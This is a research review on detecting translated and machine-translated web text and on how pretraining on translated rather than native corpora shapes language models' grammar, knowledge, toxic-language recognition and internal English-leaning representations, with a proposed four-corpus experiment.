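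Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, doubt that texts should be sorted into two classes, translated and native, because a translation can read like native text and native text can be stilted. They had a language model produce a literal and an idiomatic Chinese version of passages from *Oliver Twist*, and trained classifiers to tell the versions apart. A neural classifier was right 95.0% of the time on new passages from the novel. Its accuracy fell to 68.9% on modern American texts translated by a different model, and to 56.8% on German translations.

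Their alternative is a graded score, the difference between the log-probabilities that two small language models give a translation. One model was trained on the literal versions and the other on the idiomatic versions. The score did better on the same two tests, at 90.5% and 79.0%, but the team inflated these figures by choosing the best cut-off for each test set afterwards. The score also requires the source text, which is usually missing for a web page.

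Labelled human translations are scarce in many languages, but classifiers can be trained on machine translations instead. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) trained classifiers this way and tested them on human translations, with F1 scores of 0.81 in French and 0.85 in German.

### Naming the source language

The frequencies of the same function words also depend on the source language. Koppel and Ordan's method identified the correct source language, out of five, for 92.7% of the translated chunks, and most of its mistakes were among French, Italian and Spanish. Translations from French used "of" and "finally" unusually often, and "here" and "also" unusually rarely. For the newspaper articles, which had three possible source languages, accuracy was 86.5%.

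Machine-translated text still carries traces of its source language. *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (2021) reports identifying the source language with high accuracy when a document contained enough translated text. Kunz trained small models on English that a language model had translated from 24 languages. Models whose training text came from structurally similar languages were better at predicting each other's text.

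Koppel and Ordan, and Kunz, studied translations into English. A Swahili classifier would need examples translated into Swahili from at least English, French and Arabic. It could then help separate translated English advice articles from texts that came from elsewhere.

### Human or machine

*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) is the broadest recent test of telling machine translations from human ones. It covers English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans, using European Union legislation, medical material from the World Health Organization, conversational sentences, and FLORES+, a standard set of professionally translated sentences. Each human translation had machine counterparts made from the same source sentence, so the two kinds could not be told apart by topic.

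Seven systems produced the machine translations. Four were open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model. The other three were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team also used these three as detectors, showing them a text without its source and asking who had translated it. For comparison, they trained two smaller multilingual models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, as classifiers. The training data included 110,000 labelled examples each for English and Spanish but only 3,000 for Swahili and Afrikaans. Its machine translations came only from the four open models.

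The table gives the range of results for each language. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of human translations labelled human and the share of machine translations labelled machine, so guessing scores 50%. A chunk is a run of sentences, typically two to five, with up to 300 tokens in total.

| | Prompted models: human translations recognized | Prompted models: machine translations caught | Trained classifiers, single sentences (balanced accuracy) | Trained classifiers, chunks (balanced accuracy) |
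|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68–90% | 14–30% | 51–71% | 66–86% |
| Spanish | 79–88% | 56–60% | 64–67% | 69–80% |
| Afrikaans | 78–82% | 23–33% | 64–75% | 80–97% |
| Swahili | 73–83% | 14–46% | 55–66% | 62–84% |

In English, the prompted models labelled at least 70% of machine translations as human, so their good results on human translations don't show that they can tell the two apart. On English legislation, Claude Opus 4 labelled 74% of human translations and 77% of machine translations as human, which is no better than guessing. Including six labelled examples in the prompt did not help consistently, and in Spanish it reduced the share of machine translations correctly identified to between 25% and 41%. The three models date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

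Longer text helped the trained classifiers a lot, except that XLM-R dropped from 71% to 66% on English legislation. The classifiers also did best on translation systems they had seen in training. In every comparison for English and Spanish, they caught 6 to 12 percentage points fewer translations from the three unfamiliar commercial systems than from the four open ones. The study did not include this test for Swahili and Afrikaans, so the 97% for Afrikaans applies only to systems the classifier had seen in training.

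The catch rates can be misleading without the false-positive rates. On single sentences from the English medical texts, XLM-R caught 69% of machine translations, but it also mislabelled 67% of human translations as machine translations. Small differences between the classifiers deserve little weight, because the paper reports averages over three training runs in one place and a single run in another. Some of the "human" translations may also be machine output that a person edited.

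The study includes no native text. A classifier of this kind must label a native Swahili page as either a human or a machine translation, and the study does not show which label the page would get.

Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, translated a text into another language and back, then measured how similar the result was to the starting text. This method was 75.0% accurate on sentences in a test with French.

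### Correcting a measured share

The correction for readers' errors in the previous section also works for a detector. In the usual terms, sensitivity (*s* there) is the share of machine translations that the detector flags, and specificity (1 − *w*) is the share of human translations that it leaves unflagged. The flagged texts are a mixture of correct and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

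Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With error rates from Yemanberhan and colleagues, the formula estimates the share of machine translations among translated texts, since they tested on nothing else.

On the Afrikaans sentences from FLORES+, Claude Opus 4 had a sensitivity of 0.31 and a specificity of 0.82, so the divisor is 0.31 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.13. If it flagged 24% of a sample of translated Afrikaans texts, the estimate would be (0.24 + 0.82 − 1) / 0.13, or 46%, compared with 62% if it flagged 26%. An error of 2 points in the flagged share moves the estimate by about 15 points. In a random sample of 1,000 texts, sampling error alone is about 2.6 points either way.

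A flag on a single document is also weak evidence that it was translated. If half of the texts are machine translations, 63% of the texts that Claude Opus 4 flags are translated (0.31 / (0.31 + 0.18)), compared with 50% of texts picked at random.

On the Swahili sentences, GPT-5 flagged 14% of the machine translations (a sensitivity of 0.14) and 25% of the human ones (a specificity of 0.75), which makes the divisor −0.11. The formula still gives an estimate, but that estimate falls as the detector flags more texts. Using it would mean trusting that GPT-5 is wrong in the same way on every new text, so the method fails in practice.

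A more accurate detector removes most of this problem. On the Afrikaans set, mDeBERTa with chunks had a sensitivity of 0.978 and a specificity of 0.962. The formula's divisor is then 0.94, so an error of 2 points in the flagged share changes the estimate by about 2 points. The estimate can still be wrong if the error rates don't apply to the corpus. For example, if the true share is 50% but sensitivity is 10 points lower because newer systems produced the translations, the classifier flags about 46% of the texts and the formula gives 45%. The error rates should therefore come from labelled texts that resemble the corpus in genre, length and translation software.

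### Better translations

Detectors rely on differences between translations and other text, and good translation software leaves fewer of them. Yemanberhan and colleagues sorted machine translations by quality using COMET, an automatic score. The prompted models, given six examples, caught about 46% of the low-quality translations and 16% of the high-quality ones. mDeBERTa with chunks caught 88% of the low-quality translations and 55% of the high-quality ones. But XLM-R with chunks caught between 80% and 83% at every quality level, so better translations are not harder for every classifier to detect.

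The link exists partly because COMET scores a machine translation by comparing it with the human one. A high-scoring translation therefore tends to resemble the human version it is supposed to differ from.

Native and translated text may also be getting harder to separate. Valentini and colleagues trained their German classifier on native and human-translated speeches from the European Parliament, and it flagged every speech translated by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.3 as translated. They then repeated the test with a second classifier and a smaller collection limited to confirmed native speakers. This classifier still labelled 96.7% of human-written texts correctly, but flagged only 76.0% of Gemini's translations and 60.6% of Llama's. The earlier perfect scores may partly reflect quirks of the first collection, though the second classifier also had fewer training examples.

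### Text that a language model wrote directly

Text that a language model writes directly in German can also look translated. Valentini and colleagues had Gemini and Llama continue parliamentary speeches in German. Their classifier flagged 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, it flagged 56.6% and 34.7%. The rates were lower in Greek and Pashto.

The models avoided rare words that suggest a text was translated, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), but used common words such as *auch* ("also") about as often as translators do. A native speaker who read a small sample of single German sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated. Differences in the frequency of common words are hard to notice in one sentence, but the classifier had about 2,000 tokens.

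These results may arise because the models work partly in English internally or because they imitate translated text from their training data. The setup may also have contributed, because the opening sentences the models had to continue came from English speeches.

A classifier that labels text as native or translated has no correct answer for AI-written pages, because they have no original and nobody who speaks the language wrote them. These pages can also distort a count of translations. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 17% of recent pages with no English contain text that AI wrote or edited. If a German corpus had that share and the classifier flagged half of those pages as translated, they would add more than 8 percentage points to the apparent share of translations. It is better to treat them as a separate category, with their own labelled examples.

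### Longer passages and evidence outside the text

The simplest way to improve detection is to classify more text at once. The best results in telling native from translated text came from using about 2,000 words or tokens at a time, whereas the average document in the Slovak part of FineWeb2 has 438 words. Pooling several pages from one website would make up the difference. This assumes that the site translates either all of its pages or none, which is plausible for an advertising farm but less so for a newspaper that runs some translated agency reports.

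Finding an English original is stronger evidence of translation than any pattern of function words. Document matching can find candidates, but a match doesn't show which version came first. *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction* (2024) proposes using a translation model to calculate how probable the Indonesian text is as a translation of the English, and vice versa. The method classifies the text with the higher probability as the translation, on the assumption that translations are easier to predict from their originals than the reverse.

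Web addresses can reveal a translation even when the text reads well. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) checked all 143,708 pages in the Yiddish part of mC4, an older web corpus, for addresses with a Yiddish language code, such as "yi." at the start. It then counted the other language editions of the same site in Common Crawl. In samples of 50 sites each, suspected machine-translated sites had 25 other language editions on average, and native Yiddish sites had fewer than one. Thompson and colleagues used the number of languages in a similar way for sentences. Counting editions avoids flagging a bilingual newspaper such as the *Forward*, but it can wrongly flag a government portal that publishes properly in many languages.

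By this method, at least 29.8% of the pages were machine-translated. Another 21.9% were actually in Hebrew, and only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. Vocabulary supported the result, since words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 10.2% of the content words on the native pages but 3.6% on the suspected translations, which tended to use Germanic or international words instead. Speakers of other languages could probably make similar lists of words that translations from English underuse.

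Comparing crawls by date can reveal a sudden surge of pages from one group of sites, which suggests bulk production. Šuppa and colleagues found 1.4 million machine-generated Slovak pages on Firebase, a free hosting service. These pages were almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of one crawl in early 2023. A crawl's date also limits which software could have produced a page. GPT-5 cannot have written a page saved in 2018, so a classifier for that crawl should be trained on the output of older translation systems. A recent date rules out less, because a page saved in 2026 may have been online for twenty years.

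## Training models on translated and on native text and comparing them

Detectors make too many mistakes to split a whole corpus into native and translated text. Most researchers who compare the two avoid this problem by making the translated corpus themselves. They run web pages, usually English ones, through translation software, train one model on the output, and train another on ordinary web text in the same language. On most standard tests, the model trained on translations does about as well as the other model or better. It tends to do worse on grammar, idioms, local knowledge and toxic language. None of these studies measures ethics or AI risk directly.

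### What has to stay the same

In a controlled comparison, the two models differ only in their training corpus. They have the same design and the same number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They train on the same number of tokens, because a model trained on more text usually does better. They also use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built from Indonesian forum posts might treat a common insult as one token, while one built from translated encyclopedia articles might split it into four, which would make the insult harder to learn.

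Chance also affects the comparison, because training starts from random numbers and two runs on the same corpus produce slightly different models. Repeating each run shows how large these differences are, but pretraining is expensive, so researchers often train each model only once.

A comparison can meet all these conditions and still not isolate the effect of translation. If the translated corpus comes from carefully filtered English pages and the native corpus from an ordinary crawl, the two also differ in quality and subject.

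The "native" corpus usually contains some translated text. HPLT v2 and mC4, which supply ordinary web text for two of the studies below, both include translated pages. If a fifth of a native corpus were translated, and the effect of translated text grew in proportion to its share, the measured gap between the two models would be 80% of what it would be with an entirely native corpus.

### Grammar and prediction

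Kunz trained models on English translated from 24 languages and tested mainly how well they learned the form of the language. Indonesian and Swahili training data contains text translated in the other direction, from English, but using English allowed Kunz to use good existing grammar tests. Software also translates into English better than into most languages, so the effects in other languages could be larger.

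Each model had 125 million parameters and trained on 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text, always with the same tokenizer. Kunz measured how well the models predicted native English by their perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after seeing the text before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 15 would have a perplexity of 15, and lower is better. These are the results for the 1-gigabyte models:

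| Native English test text | Trained on native English | Best model trained on translations | Translated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 15.25 | 20.96 | Swedish |
| Wikibooks | 12.69 | 14.24 | Estonian |
| Wikinews | 11.75 | 13.28 | Swahili and Urdu |
| Wikivoyage | 15.62 | 16.87 | Maltese |

None of the models trained on translated text matched the model trained on native English on any of the four test sets. The 37% gap on web pages probably exaggerates the effect of translation, because those pages and the native model's training text both came from FineWeb. On the other three test sets, the model trained on the best translated corpus was 8% to 13% behind.

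To test grammar, Kunz used pairs of sentences that differ in one error, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and counted how often a model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. With 1 gigabyte of training text, the native model got 75.4% right according to the results table, or 76.0% according to the paper's text. The models trained on translations got between 69.0% and 74.4%, excluding languages with less than a gigabyte of text. They tended to do better when the source language had syntax more like English (a correlation of 0.61). With only 100 megabytes, a few of them scored slightly above the native model, so training on translations clearly hurt grammar only with more data.

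Perplexity also depends on a text's content. The English translated from Telugu contained nearly twice as many people's names as native English text of the same size, and several other models predicted it badly. Scores on the grammar pairs depend less on content, so they are better evidence about form.

Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya had found a similar loss in grammar in an earlier study, *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data* (2024). They trained models of 28 and 85 million parameters on translated and native text in Hindi, Gujarati and English. In one test, the models judged whether English sentences were acceptable, with guessing scored as 0 and perfect performance as 100. The larger model trained on native English scored 40.3, and the one trained on English translated from Hindi scored 34.0. Their averages across all the English tests were much closer, at 76.9 and 74.6.

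In Hindi, a model trained on native text averaged 77.6 on tests such as classifying news and reviews, while a model trained on text translated from English averaged 74.3. Filtering the translations raised the second model's average to 76.6. The filter, a small model trained on native Hindi, discarded the translations with the highest perplexity. It may also have discarded good Hindi on unfamiliar subjects, because such a model predicts text on familiar subjects more easily. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the remaining translations being closer in content to native text.

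### General ability

By 2025, researchers were translating enough text to train models that could compete with commercial ones of similar size. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages into nine languages, including Indonesian, Swahili and Arabic. They used a small version of NLLB-200, which translated each sentence separately. The resulting corpus, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens, including the English originals.

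They then trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on this corpus alone. It averaged 43.8% on tests in the nine languages, level with a version of Google's Gemma twice its size and ahead of small versions of Llama 3.2 (40.4%) and Qwen2.5 (42.3%). In Swahili, it beat Gemma by more than four points.

This shows that a model can learn a lot from translations, but not whether it would have learned more from native text. The competing models differed in design, size and training data, and Wang and colleagues did not train a matching model on native text. Most of the tests were also translated or adapted from English ones.

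Native speakers wrote one test, COPAL-ID, from scratch in Indonesian rather than translating it. Its questions about cause and effect depend on local culture. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. TransWebLLM scored 48.8%, the lowest of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested. The others included Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, which TransWebLLM had beaten on the other Indonesian tests.

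Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They translated about 100 billion tokens of English web text into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The Maltese portion has 178 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion in HPLT 3.0. A developer who combined the two would have a Maltese corpus more than 99% translated from English.

The test models each had about 2 billion parameters, shared a design and tokenizer, and were trained on 100 billion tokens. One model was trained on native text from HPLT v2 and the others on the translations. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, a model trained on translations reached the native model's final score after 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer than the native model used. After all 100 billion tokens, its score was about 15% higher than the native model's.

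This gain could come from the English source, which consisted of the pages that a quality classifier had rated highest, whereas HPLT v2 is a broader collection. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that translation itself may have contributed nothing. To separate the effects of translation and filtering, they would have to filter the native text just as strictly, which is possible in Italian but would leave very little text in Maltese. They also trained each model only once, although a 15% difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

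The results were different for Norwegian. Four models had the same design and differed only in their Norwegian text. Two were trained on native text, from HPLT v2 and HPLT 3.0, and two on text from different translation systems. The models trained on native text were better at completing Norwegian idioms and at answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK, many of them about Norway. This was true in both of Norway's written standards and at all 11 points in training when the models were tested. But later in training, the models trained on translations did better on two tests that people had adapted from English, one of common sense and one of elementary science.

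Source quality might explain some of the loss on idioms. The English classifier favoured formal, factual pages, and equally formal pages by Norwegian writers might also contain few idioms. Source quality explains the quiz results less well, because factual Norwegian pages would still cover Norwegian geography and history, which English pages mention much less.

*WAON* (2025) shows how large such differences in content can be. It compares models that match pictures with text after fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) on three sets of 10 million pictures with Japanese captions. Fine-tuning on captions translated from English lowered accuracy on Japanese culture from 87.8% to 76.8%, but it also gave the largest improvement of the three sets on a Japanese version of ImageNet, a general test of recognizing objects. Native captions mentioned Japanese cultural concepts 5 to 12 times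 as often as the translated ones. The pictures also differed, so wording alone can't explain the result.

### Why tests translated from English favour translated text

The ranking of the Norwegian models depended on where the test came from. Tests adapted or translated from English cover topics that also appear on English pages. A survey, *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), notes that translated tests can bring in assumptions about school curricula, possible answers and common knowledge. A model trained on translated American educational pages has already seen this kind of material.

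Models trained on translated text may also do better on translated tests because the wording is similar. Many multiple-choice tests count the answer the model gives the highest probability as its choice, so a model should handle questions and answers more easily if they contain the same literal phrasing as its training text. The effect could be largest when the same software translated both the training text and the test.

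Idahl and colleagues looked for signs of such an overlap. For each test question, they searched the native and translated corpora together for the 20 documents whose representations were most similar to the question's. If both corpora covered the subject equally well, about half of the 20 would be translations. On average, translations made up 82% of the documents for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 53% for HellaSwag, which asks how a scene continues. They present this as a description of the corpora, since it does not show that the overlap caused the higher scores.

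The training text could also have contained the test questions. To check this, the researchers identified about 35,000 English documents that shared phrases with common tests and trained small models with and without them. The models did equally well either way, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation.

Translated tests can also miss differences in the quality of the language. In Swedish, models trained on the output of three translation systems got almost the same scores. When a language model judged how fluently the models continued sentences in five languages, it ranked those trained on the output of better translation systems higher, and none of the three fell behind the native model. Human raters preferred the native model's text in five of six languages, but they gave only 482 ratings, half of them for Swedish. Wang and colleagues also found little difference when they replaced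 NLLB-200 with a language model that translated longer passages. A good score on a translated test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned natural Swedish or Indonesian.

This bias matters less for some comparisons. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, gave 29 models native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages and a translated version of MMLU, a broad English knowledge test. They compared how the tests ranked the models using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.85 between translated MMLU and the NRK quiz, so the two agreed on more than nine pairs in ten. It was only 0.51 between translated MMLU and a test of facts about Sweden, which was also the only test without multiple-choice answers.

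The Norwegian experiment and the study with the NRK quiz compared different things, so their results need not conflict, although they seem to. The 29 models tested on the quiz ranged from under 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, and large models tend to beat small ones on any test. Thellmann and colleagues found that translated MMLU still helped predict scores on the NRK quiz after they controlled for size and reading comprehension, though it did not significantly help predict scores on the Swedish facts. A translated test can therefore be good enough for choosing between a weak model and a strong one. It is much riskier for choosing between two corpora, because the models are then otherwise alike and a small bias towards one corpus can determine which model scores higher.

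Translated tests are useful because the task is the same in every language. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) recommends combining them with adapted and native tests. Native tests are essential when the answer depends on local knowledge or conventions, as it presumably does for many questions about harm. Translating survey questions about morality raises a similar problem.

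### Recognizing toxic language in Indonesian

*Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) comes closest to studying a concept of harm. Velasco and Roque trained models of three sizes either on native Indonesian text or on English web text they had translated into Indonesian. They trained a third set of models on the translations first and then on a billion tokens of native text.

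They also translated about 13,300 English examples, labelled as hateful, rough or clean, into Indonesian and fine-tuned every model on the translations. The models then classified native Indonesian text. The scores below are balanced accuracy over the three classes, so guessing gives about 33%. The second column is for models trained only on the labelled examples, without pretraining.

| Parameters | No pretraining | Translated text | Translated, then native text | Native text |
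|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 41.3 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 52.6 |
| 355 million | 41.8 | 44.1 | 49.5 | 53.0 |
| 774 million | 41.0 | 45.2 | 48.3 | 54.7 |

Pretraining on translations added one to four points to what a model learned from the labelled examples, while pretraining on native text added 11 to 14. The gap was about the same at every model size. Each score is an average over three rounds of fine-tuning. At 774 million parameters, the three scores varied by less than two points, so random variation in fine-tuning can't explain the gap of 9.5 points. However, each model was pretrained only once.

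The other tests showed no such gap. At the same size, the model trained on native text scored 63.7 on recognizing positive and negative opinions, and the model trained on translations scored 62.6. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model trained on translations scored higher, 61.6 to 56.6.

The native models trained on 4.3 billion tokens and the models trained on translations on 2.9 billion, so their training budgets were unequal. A general disadvantage from less data should have lowered the second group's scores on all three tests, but they did worse on only one. The smaller budget could still explain part of that gap if recognizing toxic language takes more data, for instance because insults are rare. The tokenizer was built from native text, which might also have helped the native models more with slang than with ordinary words.

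The labels carried over from English are a bigger problem. Software may turn an English slur into a harmless Indonesian word while the sentence keeps its hateful label. English-speaking annotators also decided what counted as hateful, so every model was trained on their judgments before being tested on a task based on Indonesian text. Because all the models had the same labels, the labels alone can't explain why one did better. If anything, the labeled translations should have helped the models trained on translated text, which had already been exposed to the same translation software's style. Native labels could still widen or narrow the gap, a question Velasco and Roque leave open.

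The most plausible alternative explanation is that the native corpus contained more informal language. Half of the English source consisted of educational web pages and another tenth came from Wikipedia, and insults are rare in both. The paper does not report how informal the native corpus was. If it contained many arguments and jokes, a model could have learned Indonesian insults from it that are rare in translated educational text. A corpus of native Indonesian textbooks might then have done as badly as the translations.

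The Indonesian word *anjing* ("dog") is also a common insult. A model that has mostly seen the word in translated articles about pet care may fail to recognize the insult. This is, in a sense, an effect of English on a concept, because the model has learned to associate *anjing* with what English speakers write about dogs. But it does not show whether the model classifies insults as harmful in the same cases as English speakers would.

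Velasco and Roque would have needed a third set of judgments, from English speakers rating the same Indonesian sentences in translation, to detect English influence on the models. They could then have checked whether the models' mistakes matched those judgments. A low score shows only that a model's answers differ from the Indonesian labels, as random answers would too.

### Adding native text afterwards

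If translated text mainly leaves gaps in what a model knows, adding some native text should fill them. Three of the studies tried this through continued pretraining. Doshi and colleagues added 10% more tokens, all native. Velasco and Roque added a billion native tokens to 2.9 billion translated ones. Wang and colleagues added about 90 billion tokens to TransWebLLM's 1.5 trillion. About half of the added tokens were general web text in ten languages.

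| Test | Translated text only | With later native or web text | Native text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi average | 76.6 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| Acceptability of English sentences | 34.0 | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| Indonesian grammar | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.4 |
| Indonesian toxic language | 45.2 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Indonesian cause and effect (COPAL-ID) | 48.8 | 57.6 | not tested |
| French grammar and vocabulary | 65.1 | 74.8 | not tested |

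The first two rows are from Doshi and colleagues, the next two from Velasco and Roque's largest models, and the last two from Wang and colleagues. Native text almost closed the small gap in the Hindi average. It closed about a third of the gap in toxic language and slightly less than a third of the gap in acceptability.

Some of these gains could come from longer training alone. A fair control would continue training on the same amount of extra translated text, but none of the three studies reports one. The missing control matters less for TransWebLLM, which had already been trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Training on 6% more of the same text would probably not have raised its COPAL-ID score by nine points. However, the added text was less educational than TransWebEdu as well as containing less translation, so the improvement may come from more varied subjects.

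The results also show that a model can become good at a language without learning everything its speakers know. With the same amount of native text, Velasco and Roque's models predicted Indonesian better if they had trained on translations first. In Tamil, models that had seen translations and then 2.5 billion native tokens outperformed models trained on 5 billion native tokens. But the Indonesian models trailed in recognizing toxic language, which perplexity alone would not have revealed.

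### An experiment on ethics and AI risk

A direct test would need questions about harm on which Indonesian and English speakers differ, and corpora that separate wording from content. Four would be enough:

| Corpus | Content from | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Indonesian pages | Native |
| Round-trip | The same Indonesian pages, translated into English and back | Translated |
| Translated | English pages | Translated |
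| Rewritten | The same English pages, translated and then rewritten to sound natural | Close to native |

The English pages should match the Indonesian ones in genre, length, quality and broad subject, and the Indonesian pages should come from sites whose writers are known to work in Indonesian. The subjects should not match too closely, because what people choose to write about is part of the content, and using only Indonesian pages about American concerns would hide the effect.

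Much of the material for this experiment already exists. The corpus that Kunz used contains Indonesian web pages translated into English, which would only need to be translated back, and TransWebEdu contains English pages translated into Indonesian. MultiSynt/MT does not include Indonesian, but it contains the same pages translated into Swedish and Finnish by several systems, so a second experiment could vary translation quality.

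Researchers would train a model several times on each corpus, with the same tokenizer and number of tokens. The models should see no English at first, to rule out cross-lingual transfer from English text, and they should have no post-training. Velasco and Roque's models, with up to 774 million parameters, did little better than guessing on questions about cause and effect, so models of that size would probably be too weak for moral questions. Models like those of Idahl and colleagues, with 2 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, are a more realistic minimum.

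Indonesian speakers would write the questions and answer them, and English speakers would answer careful translations. With *e*, *l* and *m* again as the shares of English speakers, Indonesian speakers and the model's answers that call an act harmful, the model's position between the two groups is:

position = (*m* − *l*) / (*e* − *l*)

A position of 0 means the model agrees with Indonesian speakers, and 1 means it agrees with English speakers. A position above 0.5 is an English echo. As in any test for an echo, the two groups must clearly differ on each question, and English speakers should be more lenient on some of them.

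Suppose 80% of English speakers and 40% of Indonesian speakers call an act harmful, and the models give these invented results:

| Corpus | Answers calling the act harmful | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 44% | 0.10 |
| Round-trip | 46% | 0.15 |
| Translated | 66% | 0.65 |
| Rewritten | 64% | 0.60 |

Translated wording moves the position by only 0.05, whether the content is Indonesian or English, while English content moves it by 0.50. Replacing English articles in this corpus with Indonesian ones would therefore have a much larger effect than removing clumsy sentences, which would change almost nothing. If all four models instead had positions near 0.5, the most likely explanation would be that they were too weak to pick up either group's view.

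Real corpora mix native and translated text, so researchers should also train models on corpora that are a quarter, a half and three quarters translated. In a further round, they should add the same English text to every corpus. If this moves the concepts of the model trained on native text closer to those of English speakers, the shift measures cross-lingual transfer. Any remaining gap between that model and the one trained on translations would show what translated text adds in a multilingual model.

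AI risk needs a different approach, because little ordinary web text is about it. Researchers could remove every page about AI from the native corpus, train one model on the rest, and then continue training separate copies of it on three sets of articles: native articles about AI, articles about AI translated from English, and articles on an unrelated subject. The third set would show how much the answers change from extra training alone. This would take far less compute than pretraining several models, and it would suit Swahili, which has too little native text for the full experiment. Researchers would first need to read the native articles closely, because a Kenyan journalist's report on AI risk may largely repeat an American press release.

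## Finding out whether a model's internal concepts are English or shared

The four-corpus experiment would require training new models, which most people who want to know what an existing model has learned cannot do. If the model's parameters are public, they can examine its internal representations instead. Researchers who do this often find English words in the middle layers of a model that is translating French into Chinese. An English word in a middle layer is weak evidence of what the concept contains, so this finding does not prove that the model's concepts are English. Models clearly use many of the same representations across languages, but no experiment so far shows whether translated text is the reason.

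### The logit lens

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. For each token in the prompt, it keeps a list of numbers called the state, and each layer adds an amount to each number. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by an output matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each vocabulary token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability of being the next token.

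States have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can also apply the output matrix early. A blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 under the name "logit lens" (a logit is a token's score before its conversion into a probability). It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a layer, such as the 50th of 80.
2. Take the state at the last token of the prompt.
3. Multiply it by the output matrix, as if this were the last layer.
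4. Convert the scores into probabilities and see which token has the highest.

For a state *h*, the probability of token *t* is:

*P*(*t*) = exp(*uₜ* · *h*) / Σ exp(*uᵥ* · *h*)

Here *uₜ* is the token's row in the output matrix. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary.

An invented model with a two-word vocabulary and three numbers per state shows the arithmetic. The first number measures how strongly the state relates to flowers. The second represents language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The third holds other information, such as context. The rows of the output matrix are (3, −1, 0) for "flower" and (2, 2, 0) for 花, the Chinese word for flower.

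| State | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | Probability of "flower" | Probability of 花 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (2, 0, 5) | 6 | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| Last layer: (2, 2, 0) | 4 | 8 | 2% | 98% |

In the middle layer, the lens outputs "flower" even though the language number is zero, so the state is no more English than Chinese. "Flower" scores higher only because its row has the larger first number. The third number, 5, affects neither score, so the lens would not detect whatever it represents.

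### From French to Chinese through English words

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Meta's Llama 2 models. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* with its translation left blank. The last layer of the smallest model correctly gave 花 the highest probability, but some middle layers favoured "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

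The team repeated this with 139 Chinese words, translating from German, French and Russian. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so they could read both probabilities directly. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, almost every token was about equally probable up to layer 40. The English word was more probable than the Chinese one from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

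Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts that are not words in any language, but that lie closer to English words because so much of the training text was English (89.7%, against 0.13% for Chinese). They prefer this to the more obvious explanation, that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese, because most of the information in the middle states did not affect the choice of word. They measured how closely each state aligned with the rows of the output matrix. Until about layer 70, alignment was only around 20% of what is typical for the rows themselves, and it rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English.

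The tokenizer probably matters too. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose with or before that of English, but in the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. If a language has no single token for an idea, the nearest available token may be an English one.

### Does the model work in English or in shared concepts?

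Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the layers. In a French sentence about a boat on a lake, Llama 3.1 reached *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* through "water", "lake" and "sun", but reached *du* and *le* directly. In general, nouns and verbs passed through English much more often than grammatical words did. The table shows the results for Mandarin.

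| Model | Languages officially covered | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23 35B | 23 | 41% |

In the table, models that cover more languages route words through English less often. But only Aya-23 officially supports Mandarin, and the models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

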